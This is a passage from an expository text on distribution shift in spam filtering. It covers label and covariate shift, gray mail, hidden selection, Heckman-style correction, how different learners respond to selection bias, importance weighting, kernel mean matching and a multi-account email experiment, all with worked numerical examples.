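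The developer can adjust the threshold instead of the probabilities. If both errors are equally bad, the filter should block a message when its uncorrected output exceeds 0.1. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 blocks a message only when the true probability of spam exceeds 0.9, which is the right threshold if blocking a ham message is nine times as bad as delivering a spam message (λ = 9). Some users would be content with that, but skipping the correction is dangerous in the other direction. If a filter trained at 90 percent spam works in an inbox with 50 percent, a message with an output of 0.9 is as likely to be ham as spam.

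Shares of spam vary this much in practice. Fawcett combined one person's spam from 2002 with the legitimate mail he had saved himself that year, and found weekly spam shares from about 0.67 to 0.99. This was not a real inbox, and it lacked the legitimate mail he had not saved. He also reports figures from a single user, Kristian Eide, who counted both kinds of mail for a month and had daily shares from 0.32 to 0.9. For a filter trained at 50 percent, Eide's range would move the multiplier between 0.47 and 9. A message with an output of 0.9 would have a true probability of 0.81 on the day with the least spam and 0.99 on the day with the most. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter should deliver the message on the first day and block it on the second. Fawcett concludes that no fixed proportion will be correct, and suggests that filters might track a running average that gives recent mail more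 weight.

If nobody has labelled the new mail, its share of spam has to be inferred from the messages themselves. Storkey reasons that if most of them contain words typical of spam, a share of 0.7 is far more plausible than a share of zero. The inference depends on assuming label shift. Suppose that half of the training mail is spam, and that 80 percent of the spam but only 20 percent of the ham contains a link. Half of the training messages then contain links, and a message with a link is spam with probability 0.8. In the new mail, 68 percent of messages contain links. Two explanations fit:

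| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spam in the new mail | 80% | 61% |
| Probability of spam, given a link | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Probability of spam, given no link | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The unlabelled messages fit both columns equally well. Tasche argues more generally that without labels from the target, it is impossible to know beforehand which shift has occurred, and that the resulting estimates tend to differ conspicuously. Labels for a random sample of the new mail would show which shift occurred.

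The correction also depends on reasonable starting probabilities, and the double counting in naive Bayes may produce odds so extreme that multiplying them by 9 makes no difference. It assumes that the mix of messages within each class stays the same, but a sudden rise in spam often comes from a new campaign, which changes the content of the spam as well as its amount.

### Mail that users label differently

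Some messages have no single correct label. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) studied messages that users could reasonably consider either spam or ham, such as newsletters and advertisements from legitimate companies. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial mail from companies they have bought from, while one-third consider it spam. Some users also change their minds and report a newsletter as spam when they tire of it.

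Chang and colleagues measured how common this "gray" mail was among 2,672,222 labelled Hotmail messages from April and May 2007. They grouped nearly identical messages into campaigns and found 41,068 campaigns of at least five messages, which made up 31.7 percent of the mail. Gray mail was 8.1 percent of all messages if a campaign counts as gray when between 20 and 80 percent of its recipients called it spam, and 21.2 percent if any disagreement counts.

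The higher figure probably includes many accidental labeling errors. Cormack cites a 3 percent error rate for Hotmail users. At that rate, if errors are independent, a campaign of 20 identical messages has a 46 percent chance of containing at least one wrong label, even if all the recipients agree about whether the message is spam. On the other hand, Chang and colleagues point out that their sample of Hotmail's traffic was small and would have missed many small campaigns.

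A filter that gives the same message the same label for everyone must make mistakes on gray mail. If 3 of 20 recipients consider a campaign spam, delivering it to all 20 causes three false negatives, and blocking it causes 17 false positives. Chang and colleagues also tested the effect of treating such disagreement as labelling error. They trained a logistic regression filter on 184,337 campaign messages from January to March and tested it on 50,841 from April and May. In some runs they replaced each campaign's labels with the majority's choice. This raised the score much more when they did it to the test labels than to the training labels, where it helped only slightly. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from no longer counting the minority's preferences, and those users would have received the same unwanted mail as before.

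The shift is between a pool of users and one user. For the commercial mail in the estimate, P(spam | x) is about one-third in the pool, but close to 0 or 1 for any particular person with settled preferences. A filter trained on the pool is therefore subject to concept shift in every individual inbox, even if the pool is a random sample of everyone's mail. If x includes the recipient's identity as well as the text, P(y | x) no longer differs, but there is then little training data for each recipient, because most users label very few messages.

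Chang and colleagues give each user a separate threshold. Their model estimates the share of mail that a user calls spam, and moves the estimate towards the overall share when the user has labelled few messages. It then multiplies the odds from the message's content by the user's odds of spam and divides by the overall odds of spam. This is the label-shift correction, with the user's share of spam as π′. The method caught up to 40 percent more of the spam in gray mail at a low false positive rate. Because the model uses only the share of mail a user rejects, two people who reject the same share get the same threshold even if each wants the newsletters the other rejects.

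### When the sender determines both text and label

Storkey and Tasche suggest choosing between covariate and label shift by asking what causes what. If the input causes the label, as smoking habits affect a person's later risk of lung cancer, a change in the inputs should not change P(y|x), so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Label shift is the natural assumption if the label causes the input. Mail doesn't quite fit either description. A spammer's purpose shapes the text, which suggests label shift, but recipients also decide the label partly by reading the text, and the sender influences both.

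A phishing message can copy a bank's account alert word for word. In a pooled collection, 20 of every 100 messages with this text come from the bank and 80 from phishers, so the probability of spam is 0.8. One of the bank's customers receives 60 genuine alerts for every 40 copies, so for that customer the probability is 0.4. This is not covariate shift, because P(y|x) differs. It is not label shift either if bank alerts make up a larger share of this customer's ham than of the pool's. Storkey calls it *source component shift*, in which the data come from several sources, each with its own mix of inputs and labels, and the proportions of the sources change. If the filter could reliably verify the sender and use it as an input, the label probabilities for each sender and text would stay the same, and the change would become covariate shift.

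Source component shift can look like selection. Storkey shows that grouping examples by their chance of selection and treating each group as a source turns any selection problem into a source problem. He does not find this translation very natural, because selection changes how people measure the world, while source component shift changes the causes themselves. The remedies also differ, since a collector can change the rule for keeping messages, but no rule applied to old mail will include senders who had not yet started writing.

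### Selection on something the filter cannot see

Suppose a company asks its users to donate mail for training, and business customers agree much more often than private ones. The donated messages do not record the account type. Of the messages with the text "Your invoice is attached", 10 percent are spam among business customers and 90 percent among private customers. If the two groups receive equal numbers of these messages, half are spam. If 90 percent of the donated ones come from business customers, only 18 percent of those donated are spam (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). Given the text, ham was therefore more likely than spam to enter the sample, even though nobody selected on the label. A hidden variable that affects both selection and the label makes selection depend on the label as well as the input. It would not have this effect if it influenced selection but was unrelated to the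 label given the text.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies data in which only some cases have labels. It gives two conditions under which the observed data determine a single answer. Selection must be unrelated to the label once the recorded inputs are known, and every input must have a probability of selection strictly between 0 and 1. The paper warns that the first condition may fail when the people or systems making decisions use unrecorded "soft information", such as interviews, documents or history.

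When that happens, the data may still limit the answer to a range. If 80 percent of the messages of some kind entered the sample, and 10 percent of those are spam, then the share of spam among all messages of that kind is between 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent, if none of the missing messages is spam, and 8 + 20 = 28 percent, if all of them are. Calculating the range requires knowing how many messages are missing, but no assumption about why. When only 2 percent enter the sample, the range is too wide to be useful.

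Heckman obtained a single answer by describing selection with an equation of its own. In his model,

y = βx + ε, and s = 1 if γz + ν > 0,

where y is a number such as income, z contains the variables that affect selection, and ε and ν stand for everything unrecorded. He assumed that ε and ν follow a joint normal distribution. If people with unexpectedly high incomes are less likely to answer the questionnaire, ε and ν have a negative correlation ρ. Among those who answer, the average of ε is then no longer zero but

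ρσ · φ(γz)/Φ(γz),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, ν has a standard deviation of 1, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The procedure has two steps. The researcher estimates γ by comparing people who entered the sample with people who did not, and then adds the ratio φ/Φ to the regression as an extra input, which absorbs the bias.

This requires z for the people who did not answer. It also works much better if z contains at least one variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on y, a condition economists call an *exclusion restriction*. Without such a variable, only the curvature of φ/Φ separates the effect of selection from the effect of x, and the ratio is nearly linear over much of its range. For donated mail, this variable might be whether the company had sent a user a reminder, if it chose whom to remind at random. A reminder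 makes donation more likely but does not affect whether a message is spam.

Economists are still trying to relax these assumptions. Boussim (2025), in *Correcting sample selection bias with categorical outcomes*, replaces Heckman's numerical y with categories and avoids strong assumptions about the distribution's shape, but still relies on exclusion restrictions. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) needs no excluded variable and relaxes the assumptions of linear selection and joint normality, but only for a particular class of models.

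Heckman's ratio is derived from a linear equation for y, so it does not carry over directly to classifiers. Mai and colleagues start from a method by the economist William Greene, which models the label with logistic regression, models selection separately, and allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. They found that Greene's method trains the classifier's weights on only the labelled records. Their method, BiasCorr, gives each unlabelled record a guessed label and an estimated chance of selection, so these records also affect the weights.

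They tested it on census records, where the task was to predict whether a person worked for the government or a private employer. They removed the labels of everyone with twelve or fewer years of education, 23,664 of the 31,655 training records. Logistic regression had a test accuracy of 86.6 percent with all the labels and 62.4 percent with the remaining ones. Greene's method reached 62.9 percent. BiasCorr reached about 70 percent when logistic regression predicted the missing labels and 85.8 percent when a neural network did. All the baselines were logistic regressions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from correcting for selection and how much from the neural network. The researchers also created the selection themselves, using education, which was recorded for everyone. A company with donated mail and no record of account types would have no equivalent variable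 to give the method.

Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, allow selection to depend on the input, the label or both, and combine several biased samples. Their guarantees require the developer to know, up to a constant factor, how each sample's chance of selection varies between examples. The samples must also overlap and together cover the whole target. For example, one sample might contain English and French mail in a ratio of 4 to 1, and another French and Slovak mail in a ratio of 1 to 2. If neither sample favours one of its languages over the other, we can use the French mail to infer that the three languages occur in the ratio 4 to 1 to 2. Without this overlap, we could not tell how common Slovak mail is compared with English.

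Laforgue and Clémençon argue that no learning method can have statistical guarantees if its users understand nothing about how the examples were selected. The direct way to find out is to label some of the examples that were left out, since Tasche points out that the general formulas for correcting for selection that depends on both input and label need those labels. For spam filters, that means reading private mail that was left out of the collection.

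## When a change in the inputs alone spoils a classifier

Covariate shift can harm a classifier even though P(y|x) is the same in proxy and target. A filter that used the exact P(y|x) would make the best decision about any message in both, but real filters have to estimate P(y|x) with a model of limited form. Most training programs set the model's weights by reducing the total error over the training messages. Common kinds of message contribute most to that total, so a change in the mix can change the filter.

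### Local and global learners

Zadrozny sorts learning methods by what their classifiers depend on as the training set grows without limit. If the classifier depends only on P(y|x), the learner is *local*, and covariate shift does not affect it in that limit. If the classifier also depends on P(x), the learner is *global*.

She classes logistic regression as local because it fits a formula for P(y|x) directly. Selection that depends only on the input doesn't change P(y|x), so the correct weights are the same in the selected sample as in the full population. She scattered 1,000 points between −10 and 10, drew their labels from a known logistic curve, and then kept points with a probability that rose from left to right. Few points remained on the left, but the fitted curve and the dividing line between the classes hardly moved.

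Naive Bayes estimates how often each word appears in spam and in ham, and selection on the input changes those frequencies. Bayes' rule would cancel the changes if the filter estimated the frequency of every complete message in each class, but they don't cancel when it multiplies word frequencies as if the words were independent.

Suppose, for example, that the only features of a message that matter are a link and the word "offer". The collector keeps every message that has both features or neither, but only one in eight of those that have exactly one.

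| Message contains | True probability of spam | Messages in target | Messages in proxy | Naive Bayes trained on target | Naive Bayes trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Link only | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Offer" only | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

In the target, two-thirds of spam and one-third of ham contain a link, so a link gives odds of 2 to 1 that a message is spam. The word "offer" gives the same odds, and multiplying the two gives 4 to 1, which is the correct probability of 0.8. In the proxy, the shares are 77 and 23 percent, so each feature gives odds of 3.4 to 1 and the two together give 11.6 to 1, a probability of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter trained on the proxy blocks every message that has both features, although a fifth of them are ham. Logistic regression trained on enough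 of the same proxy data would recover the true probabilities.

Decision trees classify a message by testing one feature at a time. Programs such as C4.5 and CART choose each test by how well it separates the classes. Zadrozny calls these learners global because that separation depends on the mix of inputs. In the example, 67 percent of target messages with a link are spam, compared with 77 percent in the proxy, so a tree trained on the proxy may use different tests from one trained on target messages.

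Support vector machines can be of either type. The hard-margin version requires every training message to lie on the correct side of the boundary. Thinning out one region does not systematically move that boundary, provided some messages from every region can still enter the sample. The soft-margin version, which real mail requires, minimises

½ a·a + C Σ ξᵢ,

where a contains the word weights, ξᵢ is the penalty for message i if it falls inside the margin or on the wrong side, and C sets the importance of the penalties. A region with more messages contributes more penalties, so the boundary shifts to suit it. Zadrozny therefore considers this version global.

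A test score is an average over inputs, so covariate shift can change it even for a local learner. Zadrozny therefore argues that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

### An experiment with census records

Zadrozny tested her analysis on Adult, a public set of census records often used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. She made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each of several training sizes, up to about 20,000 records, and tested every classifier on the full test set.

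Three of the four methods behaved as she had predicted. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. The error of naive Bayes on biased samples rose with more training data. The soft-margin support vector machine improved with more data, but the gap between its biased and unbiased versions did not close.

Zadrozny's analysis classed C4.5, a decision tree learner, as global, but it performed very well on the biased samples. She suggested that selection may bias the choice of splits without biasing the estimates at the ends of the branches. The link example shows how this could happen. A tree that splits on both features, in either order, ends with four groups, and the share of spam within each is correct in the proxy data. If the tree stops after one split, the share is wrong.

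Zadrozny called for more research on trees. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023) provides some of the theory, with a method that automatically adapts how much it prunes a tree to the amount of shift. Its guarantees are for dyadic trees, which are built by repeatedly halving the input space. C4.5 instead uses the labels to choose its splits, so the guarantees don't explain why C4.5 did well on the Adult dataset.

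### Whether the model can express the truth

Zadrozny later revised her classification with Fan, Davidson and colleagues in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They object that she had made different assumptions about different learners. She had assumed that logistic regression could express the true P(y|x), but that naive Bayes and trees could not. They argue that almost any learner can be local on one dataset and global on another, depending on whether its family of models contains the true P(y|x).

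Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its weights gives the true relation between input and label, and *well-specified* otherwise. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) applies the same distinction to regression under covariate shift.

To show that naive Bayes can be local, Fan and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples with 20 yes-or-no features. One feature alone determined the probability of a positive label, and a different one determined the chance of selection. Naive Bayes did about as well with biased training data as with unbiased. Decision trees did too when ten features determined the label and selection depended on one of the other ten.

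The objection is sound, but the proposed rule is too simple. In the link example, naive Bayes can represent the true probabilities, and it learns them when trained on the target data. It gets them wrong when trained on the proxy data, because selection has made the two features dependent within each class. A learner is safe from a change in the inputs alone only if its model family includes the true probabilities and its training procedure recovers them whatever the distribution of inputs. Logistic regression meets the second condition if the training set covers the target inputs and is large enough.

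Fan and colleagues also compared learners on real text from pairs of internet discussion groups. For biased training, they trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. In the group about guns, for example, "Waco" was common in the older posts and absent from the newer ones. For unbiased training, they shuffled all the posts before dividing them. The table shows the percentage of errors, first for unbiased and then for biased training, on the three pairs where they report that bias did harm.

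| Learner | Baseball or hockey | Middle East or guns | Mac or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 22.2 → 24.6 | 11.0 → 10.7 | 19.4 → 21.1 |
| Decision tree | 13.3 → 15.7 | 10.5 → 20.3 | 14.1 → 18.4 |
| Logistic regression | 11.9 → 11.4 | 10.15 → 10.3 | 11.1 → 10.7 |
| Support vector machine | 24.8 → 26.1 | 18.4 → 21.4 | 22.9 → 23.6 |

Bias harmed the decision tree most here, although the tree had performed well on Adult. Fan and colleagues write that bias also harmed logistic regression on these pairs, but its error changed by half a point at most and fell on two of the three. Their results fit Zadrozny's original classification better than their description of those results does.

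It is also doubtful that the experiment isolates covariate shift. Fan and colleagues infer from the matching class proportions in the training and test data that selection depended only on the input. But in the invented mailbox, the proxy and target data can both be half spam even when selection depends on the input and label together.

### When the best classifier stays the same

Whether selection changes the best possible classifier is a separate question from whether a particular learner will find it. Hein answers the first with a *selection index*. In terms of r(x), the ratio of spam's chance of selection to ham's for the same content, the index is

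i(x) = (r(x) − 1)/(r(x) + 1).

It runs from −1, if selection strongly favours ham, to 1, if it strongly favours spam. Let η(x) = 2P(spam | x) − 1 be the lean towards spam in the proxy, on the same scale. When both errors are equally bad and every example has some chance of selection, the best decision is the same in proxy and target if and only if

|η(x)| ≥ i(x) where the proxy leans towards spam, and

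|η(x)| ≥ −i(x) where it leans towards ham.

Wherever the proxy favors a class, it must favor it at least as strongly as selection did. Under covariate shift the index is zero everywhere, so the condition always holds.

If the condition holds, selection does no lasting harm to a learner flexible enough to approach the best classifier on any distribution. Hein illustrates the risk to a less flexible learner with a checkerboard of four squares, in which diagonally opposite squares have the same label. The two lower squares contained 80 percent of the points in training but 20 percent in the test distribution, where one upper square alone contained 70 percent. Each point had the same label in both distributions.

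A support vector machine with a straight boundary had an error of 28.8 percent on the training distribution and 72.4 percent on the test distribution, which is worse than guessing. This is mostly because a vertical line that classifies both lower squares correctly gets both upper squares wrong, giving an error of 20 percent in training and 80 percent in the test. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries, the error rose only from 5.3 to 7.9 percent. Both machines' errors are averages over 20 runs with 200 training points each. Hein concludes that Zadrozny's verdict on soft-margin support vector machines holds for those too inflexible to approach the best classifier.

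More recent theory supports ordinary training when the model is well-specified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. They prove that, without target labels, no method has a better worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. With n training examples, the extra loss on the target is roughly

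Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the proxy and the target, which measure how precisely each distribution's data determine the weights. I_S⁻¹ describes the uncertainty in weights learned from the proxy, and I_T describes how much an error in each weight raises the loss on the target. Without a shift, the trace of I_S⁻¹I_T equals the number of weights. If the model has a separate weight for each kind of message, the trace is the sum of the ratios between each kind's share of the target and its share of the proxy. A kind that makes up 5 percent of the target and 0.1 percent of the proxy contributes 50 to the sum, instead of the 1 it would contribute without a shift.

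Even a shift in something irrelevant to the label hurts a classifier. In a logistic regression example with d inputs, Ge and colleagues move the target a distance r in a direction that does not affect the label. The trace rises from about d to about d + r², because the model has to learn from the data that this direction does not matter.

They argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well-specified. But their guarantee applies only above a minimum number of training examples. In the logistic regression example, the minimum they prove grows at least as fast as d⁴, so 1,000 words would require about a trillion messages. They concede that this minimum may be higher than necessary, but the theorem offers little direct assurance about a filter trained on ten thousand messages.

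When the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can provably converge to the wrong classifier, however much proxy data it has. Weighting the examples can correct this, but Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that a few very large weights can make the result unstable.

### Too few examples, or none

Zadrozny's distinction applies to unlimited data. In a finite sample, covariate shift affects local learners too, because estimates of P(y|x) are less precise for inputs that selection has made rare. Suppose one kind of message makes up 5 percent of the target and 0.1 percent of the proxy, and half of these messages are spam in both. A random sample of 10,000 target messages contains about 500 of this kind, and the estimate of their spam rate is typically off by about 2 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 proxy messages contains about ten,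 and the typical error is about 16 points.

If selection removes a kind of message completely, the coverage condition fails and a larger sample does not help. Suppose the proxy contains only short spam messages with links and long ham messages without links, while the target contains only long messages with links and short messages without them. The rules "block messages with links" and "block short messages" both make no mistakes on the proxy. They disagree about every message in the target, so if one makes no mistakes there, the other misclassifies every message.

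*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses an example with this structure to show that adaptation is impossible without overlap or some further assumption. Unlabelled target mail does not help, because it fits both rules equally well. A logistic regression filter would still give every target message a probability, but that probability would come from the model's formula, not from any example of such mail.

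P(y|x) can formally be the same in the proxy and the target even if the two have no messages in common. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) points out that nobody could then learn P(y|x) from the proxy. Showing that a shift is covariate shift therefore does not show that training on the proxy will work.

Coverage is also harder when the inputs are detailed. With 1,000 possible words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and most longer messages in an inbox will have a combination that no training message has. Filters work despite this because they rely on words or patterns that many messages share.

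### When the filter uses only part of a message

Relying on shared features creates a different problem. Let z be the part of a message that the filter uses, such as its language or a list of numbers computed by a neural network. Johansson and colleagues show why P(y|z) can differ between proxy and target even if P(y|x) does not. In the target,

P(spam | z) = Σ P(spam | x) · P_target(x) / Σ P_target(x),

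where both sums run over all the messages x that share the same z. The formula for the proxy has P_proxy(x) in place of P_target(x). The label probability of each message is the same in both, but the average changes with the mix of messages that share z.

In the invented mailbox, for example, if the full text always determines the label, the shift in whole messages is a covariate shift, but it becomes a concept shift for a filter that uses only the message's language. With equal amounts of spam and ham, the probability that a second-language message is spam is 100/105, or 95 percent, in the proxy and 0.02/0.07, or 29 percent, in the target. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) calls this effect "latent concept shift".

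The change is large enough to reverse the best decision for second-language mail. With r = 50, Hein's selection index is 49/51, or 0.96, while the lean towards spam in the proxy is 0.90, so his condition fails. A filter that blocks all second-language mail misclassifies 2.5 percent of all target messages, while one that delivers it all misclassifies 1 percent. The invented filter blocks only 60 percent of second-language ham, so it must also use other content.

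A hundred times more proxy data would contain 10,000 spam and 500 legitimate messages in the second language, still 95 percent spam. The extra data could help a filter that used the full text, since it would have 500 legitimate messages to learn from instead of five, but a filter that used only the language would estimate the same wrong proportion more precisely.

A reduced set of features z is safe for a target if P(y|z) is the same there as in the proxy. Tasche proves that this holds for every target the proxy covers if and only if z is *sufficient*, meaning that the discarded information would not improve prediction in the proxy. A developer can partly check this with labelled proxy data by testing whether the rest of the text helps to predict the label among messages with the same z. The mailbox has only five ham messages in the second language for this test. Tasche also notes that a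 feature set that fails the test may still be safe for some targets.

Label shift does not have this weakness, because if the make-up of each class stays the same for whole messages, it also stays the same for any feature computed from them. Tasche therefore calls covariate shift "fragile".

The decision to block or deliver is also a summary of the message, and usually an insufficient one, so precision can change under covariate shift even if the filter does not. In the earlier example, a filter that blocks every message with a link would have a precision of 77 percent on the proxy data and 67 percent on the target data.

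Neural networks learn their own features from the proxy labels, so nobody chooses z directly. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, measure the resulting problem as the average difference between P_proxy(spam | z) and P_target(spam | z) over target messages. For the invented mailbox, with language as the only feature, this difference is about 0.035, and two-thirds of it comes from second-language mail, which is only 3.5 percent of the messages. Their general bound on the target error includes a term proportional to this difference, and fitting the final classifier to more proxy messages does not reduce that term.

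## Reweighting the available data toward the target

If a kind of message is three times as common in a user's inbox as in the training collection, a developer can count each training example of that kind three times. The *importance weight* of a message x is

w(x) = P_target(x)/P_proxy(x),

the number of times more frequent x is in the target than in the proxy. Estimating these weights takes messages from the target but no labels for them. That suits email, because a provider can run a program over inboxes that its staff may not read.

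### The bias correction theorem

Zadrozny proved that weighting removes the effect of selection on the input. Suppose that P(y|x) is the same in proxy and target, and that the proxy covers the target. Then, for any classifier h and any loss ℓ,

E_proxy[w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y)]

= Σ P_proxy(x) · P(y|x) · [P_target(x)/P_proxy(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ P_target(x) · P(y|x) · ℓ(h(x), y) = L_target(h),

where the sums run over all pairs of x and y. A developer who minimises the weighted loss on proxy data is therefore minimising, on average, the loss on the target. The same weights can correct a test score.

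The proof requires coverage because a message with P_proxy(x) = 0 never appears in the first sum, so the total omits its share of the target loss. It also requires covariate shift because it uses the same P(y|x) for both distributions. The cancellation would also work with a label-dependent weight, p_target(x, y)/p_proxy(x, y), which would correct any shift as long as the proxy covers the target. But estimating this weight generally requires labelled target mail or an assumption such as label shift.

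Zadrozny writes the weight as P(s = 1)/P(s = 1 | x), which is the same ratio by Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 percent of an inbox's messages have attachments, and a collector keeps one in ten of these and all the messages without attachments. The collector keeps 82 percent of the mail overall, so the weights are 0.82/0.1 = 8.2 for messages with attachments and 0.82/1 = 0.82 for the rest.

In the earlier example with links and the word "offer", the weights are 0.61 for messages with both features or neither, and 4.9 for messages with exactly one. Weighting restores the target's 10 to 8 mix of these two groups, and naive Bayes then gives messages with both features the correct spam probability of 0.8 instead of 0.92.

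Logistic regression got that example right without weights. *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (Bickel, 2009) cites a proof by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira that, with unlimited data, weighting improves predictions only if the model is misspecified. Weighting a well-specified model just makes it somewhat less precise.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled mail

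Nobody knows P_target or P_proxy. A developer could estimate both and take their ratio, but Huang, Smola and colleagues warn in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the estimated proxy distribution can produce very large weights. They also consider it unnecessary to estimate two whole distributions when only the ratio is needed.

A second classifier can supply the ratio directly. The developer mixes n_p proxy messages with n_t target messages, marks each with the group it came from, and trains the classifier to output c(x), the probability that message x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

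c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = n_t · P_target(x) / [n_p · P_proxy(x)],

and therefore

w(x) = (n_p/n_t) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With groups of equal size, an output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, an output of 0.75 gives 3, and an output of 0.98 gives 49. An output of 0.99 gives 99, so near the top of the scale an error of one percentage point can double a weight.

The result depends on which parts of a message the second classifier uses. In the invented mailbox, the correct weights for ham are 0.80/0.949 = 0.84 for ordinary mail, 0.15/0.05 = 3 for newsletters and receipts, and 0.05/0.001 = 50 for the second language. Spam has a weight of 1. A classifier that uses only the language cannot produce these weights. If half of the mail is spam, second-language messages make up 3.5 percent of the inbox and 1.05 percent of the proxy, so every second-language message, spam or ham, gets a weight of 3.3. The weighted proxy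 then contains the right amount of second-language mail, but far too much of it is still spam.

The classifier has more information when it sees the full text. In 10,000 unlabelled inbox messages, about 250 are second-language ham and 100 are second-language spam, while the proxy has 5 such ham messages and 100 such spam messages. The classifier can learn that messages like those 250 are much more common in the inbox than in the proxy, even though they aren't labelled as ham.

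### Kernel mean matching

Huang and colleagues proposed a different method, *kernel mean matching*, which weights the proxy messages so that their weighted average features match the average features of the target messages. If the features are the words a message contains, the program adjusts the weights until each word is as common in the weighted proxy data as in the target data.

Two distributions can differ even when their word frequencies match. In the example with links and "offer", half the messages contain a link and half contain "offer" in both proxy and target, so the averages match with all weights equal to 1. The method therefore uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two messages are and represents a much larger set of features, including combinations of words. With a *universal* kernel, the averages of these features determine the entire distribution, so with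 unlimited data only the true weights make them match.

Given m proxy messages xᵢ and m′ target messages x′ⱼ, the program chooses weights βᵢ to minimise

‖(1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m′) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

where Φ lists the features. Each βᵢ must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the average weight must be close to 1.

Bickel shows that this is close to training a support vector machine to separate proxy messages from target messages. Kernel mean matching gives many messages a weight of exactly 0 or exactly B, whereas logistic regression never gives a weight of 0. Kernel mean matching also produces weights only for the training messages, so a developer cannot check its settings on held-out messages in the usual way, although Bickel derives a rule for weighting new messages that would make this possible.

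The experimental evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues ran 23 experiments on standard datasets, selecting the training examples unevenly. Kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in all of them and was the most accurate method in 13, sometimes beating weights based on the true selection probabilities. It helped even in some experiments where selection depended on the label, which violates the method's main assumption.

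Kernel mean matching did worse in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008), where it had a higher error than unweighted training on four of nine regression datasets. A simpler method improved on unweighted training on all nine. It grouped similar examples with a decision tree and weighted each group by the inverse of the share of it that was sampled. The comparison favoured both correction methods, because the researchers tried ten random biases for each dataset and reported the one where ideal weights helped most.

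On the puma8nh dataset, kernel mean matching lowered the error from 1.1 to 0.83 for Huang and colleagues but raised it from 0.685 to 0.903 for Cortes and colleagues. The two teams selected their samples differently. Huang and colleagues also set the kernel's width separately for each dataset, while Cortes and colleagues used the same formula for all of them. The method's success may depend heavily on such settings, and Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose them.

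### A test on nine mail accounts

In 2006, Bickel and Scheffer tested weighting on email in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*. Their industrial partner ran several million mail accounts. Its customers would not label their own mail, and the researchers were not allowed to read it, but a program could process the unlabelled messages.

Bickel and Scheffer needed labels to measure the results, so they built nine accounts from public mail. Seven each contained the ham of a different Enron employee, and two contained posts from German newsgroups, one about travel and one about architecture. Each account had between 1,189 and 5,983 ham messages and between 2,551 and 6,530 spam messages. The spam for each account came from a different spam trap, archive or personal collection, or from a separate part of one.

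The labelled training set came from other sources. Its 5,500 ham messages consisted of 4,000 from SpamAssassin, 1,000 newsletters and 500 from an eighth Enron employee. The 5,000 spam messages had come through blacklisted servers. Bickel and Scheffer discarded the headers and recorded which of 834,661 terms each message contained.

They compared four support vector machines, all trained on the same labelled mixture. The weights entered the soft-margin formula as

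½ v·v + C Σ w(xᵢ) ξᵢ,

so that a penalty ξᵢ on a message with a weight of 3 counted three times. The baseline filter used no weights. The "one size fits all" filter estimated a single set of weights from everyone's inboxes combined, and the individual filter estimated them from the new user's inbox alone. The last filter, which they called Dirichlet-enhanced, combined the new user's inbox with what the other inboxes had shown.

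Bickel and Scheffer treated each account in turn as the new user. They sampled up to 2,048 of its messages as the unlabelled inbox, measured each filter's 1 − AUC on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

The individual filter reduced 1 − AUC by 35 to 40 percent when the inbox held many messages, but it had little to learn from when the inbox held few. The one-size-fits-all filter's results hardly depended on the size of the new inbox, and it beat the individual filter only when that inbox was very small. The Dirichlet-enhanced filter reduced 1 − AUC by about 35 percent for a new account and by almost 40 percent once many messages had arrived.

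The baseline AUC was already over 0.99. Reducing the share of misranked pairs by 40 percent takes an AUC of 0.990 to 0.994, so the filter misranks 6 instead of 10 of every 1,000 pairs of spam and ham. Bickel and Scheffer point out that a provider could use the improvement to block less ham, but they did not report false positive rates, so the study does not show how much less.

#### What the shared prior adds

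The Dirichlet-enhanced filter is named after the Dirichlet process, a probability model for how new cases resemble old ones. Under this model, before a new user receives any mail, the user's weights probably resemble those of some existing user. With n existing users, the chance that the new user's weights are unlike anyone's is α/(α + n), where the developer sets α.

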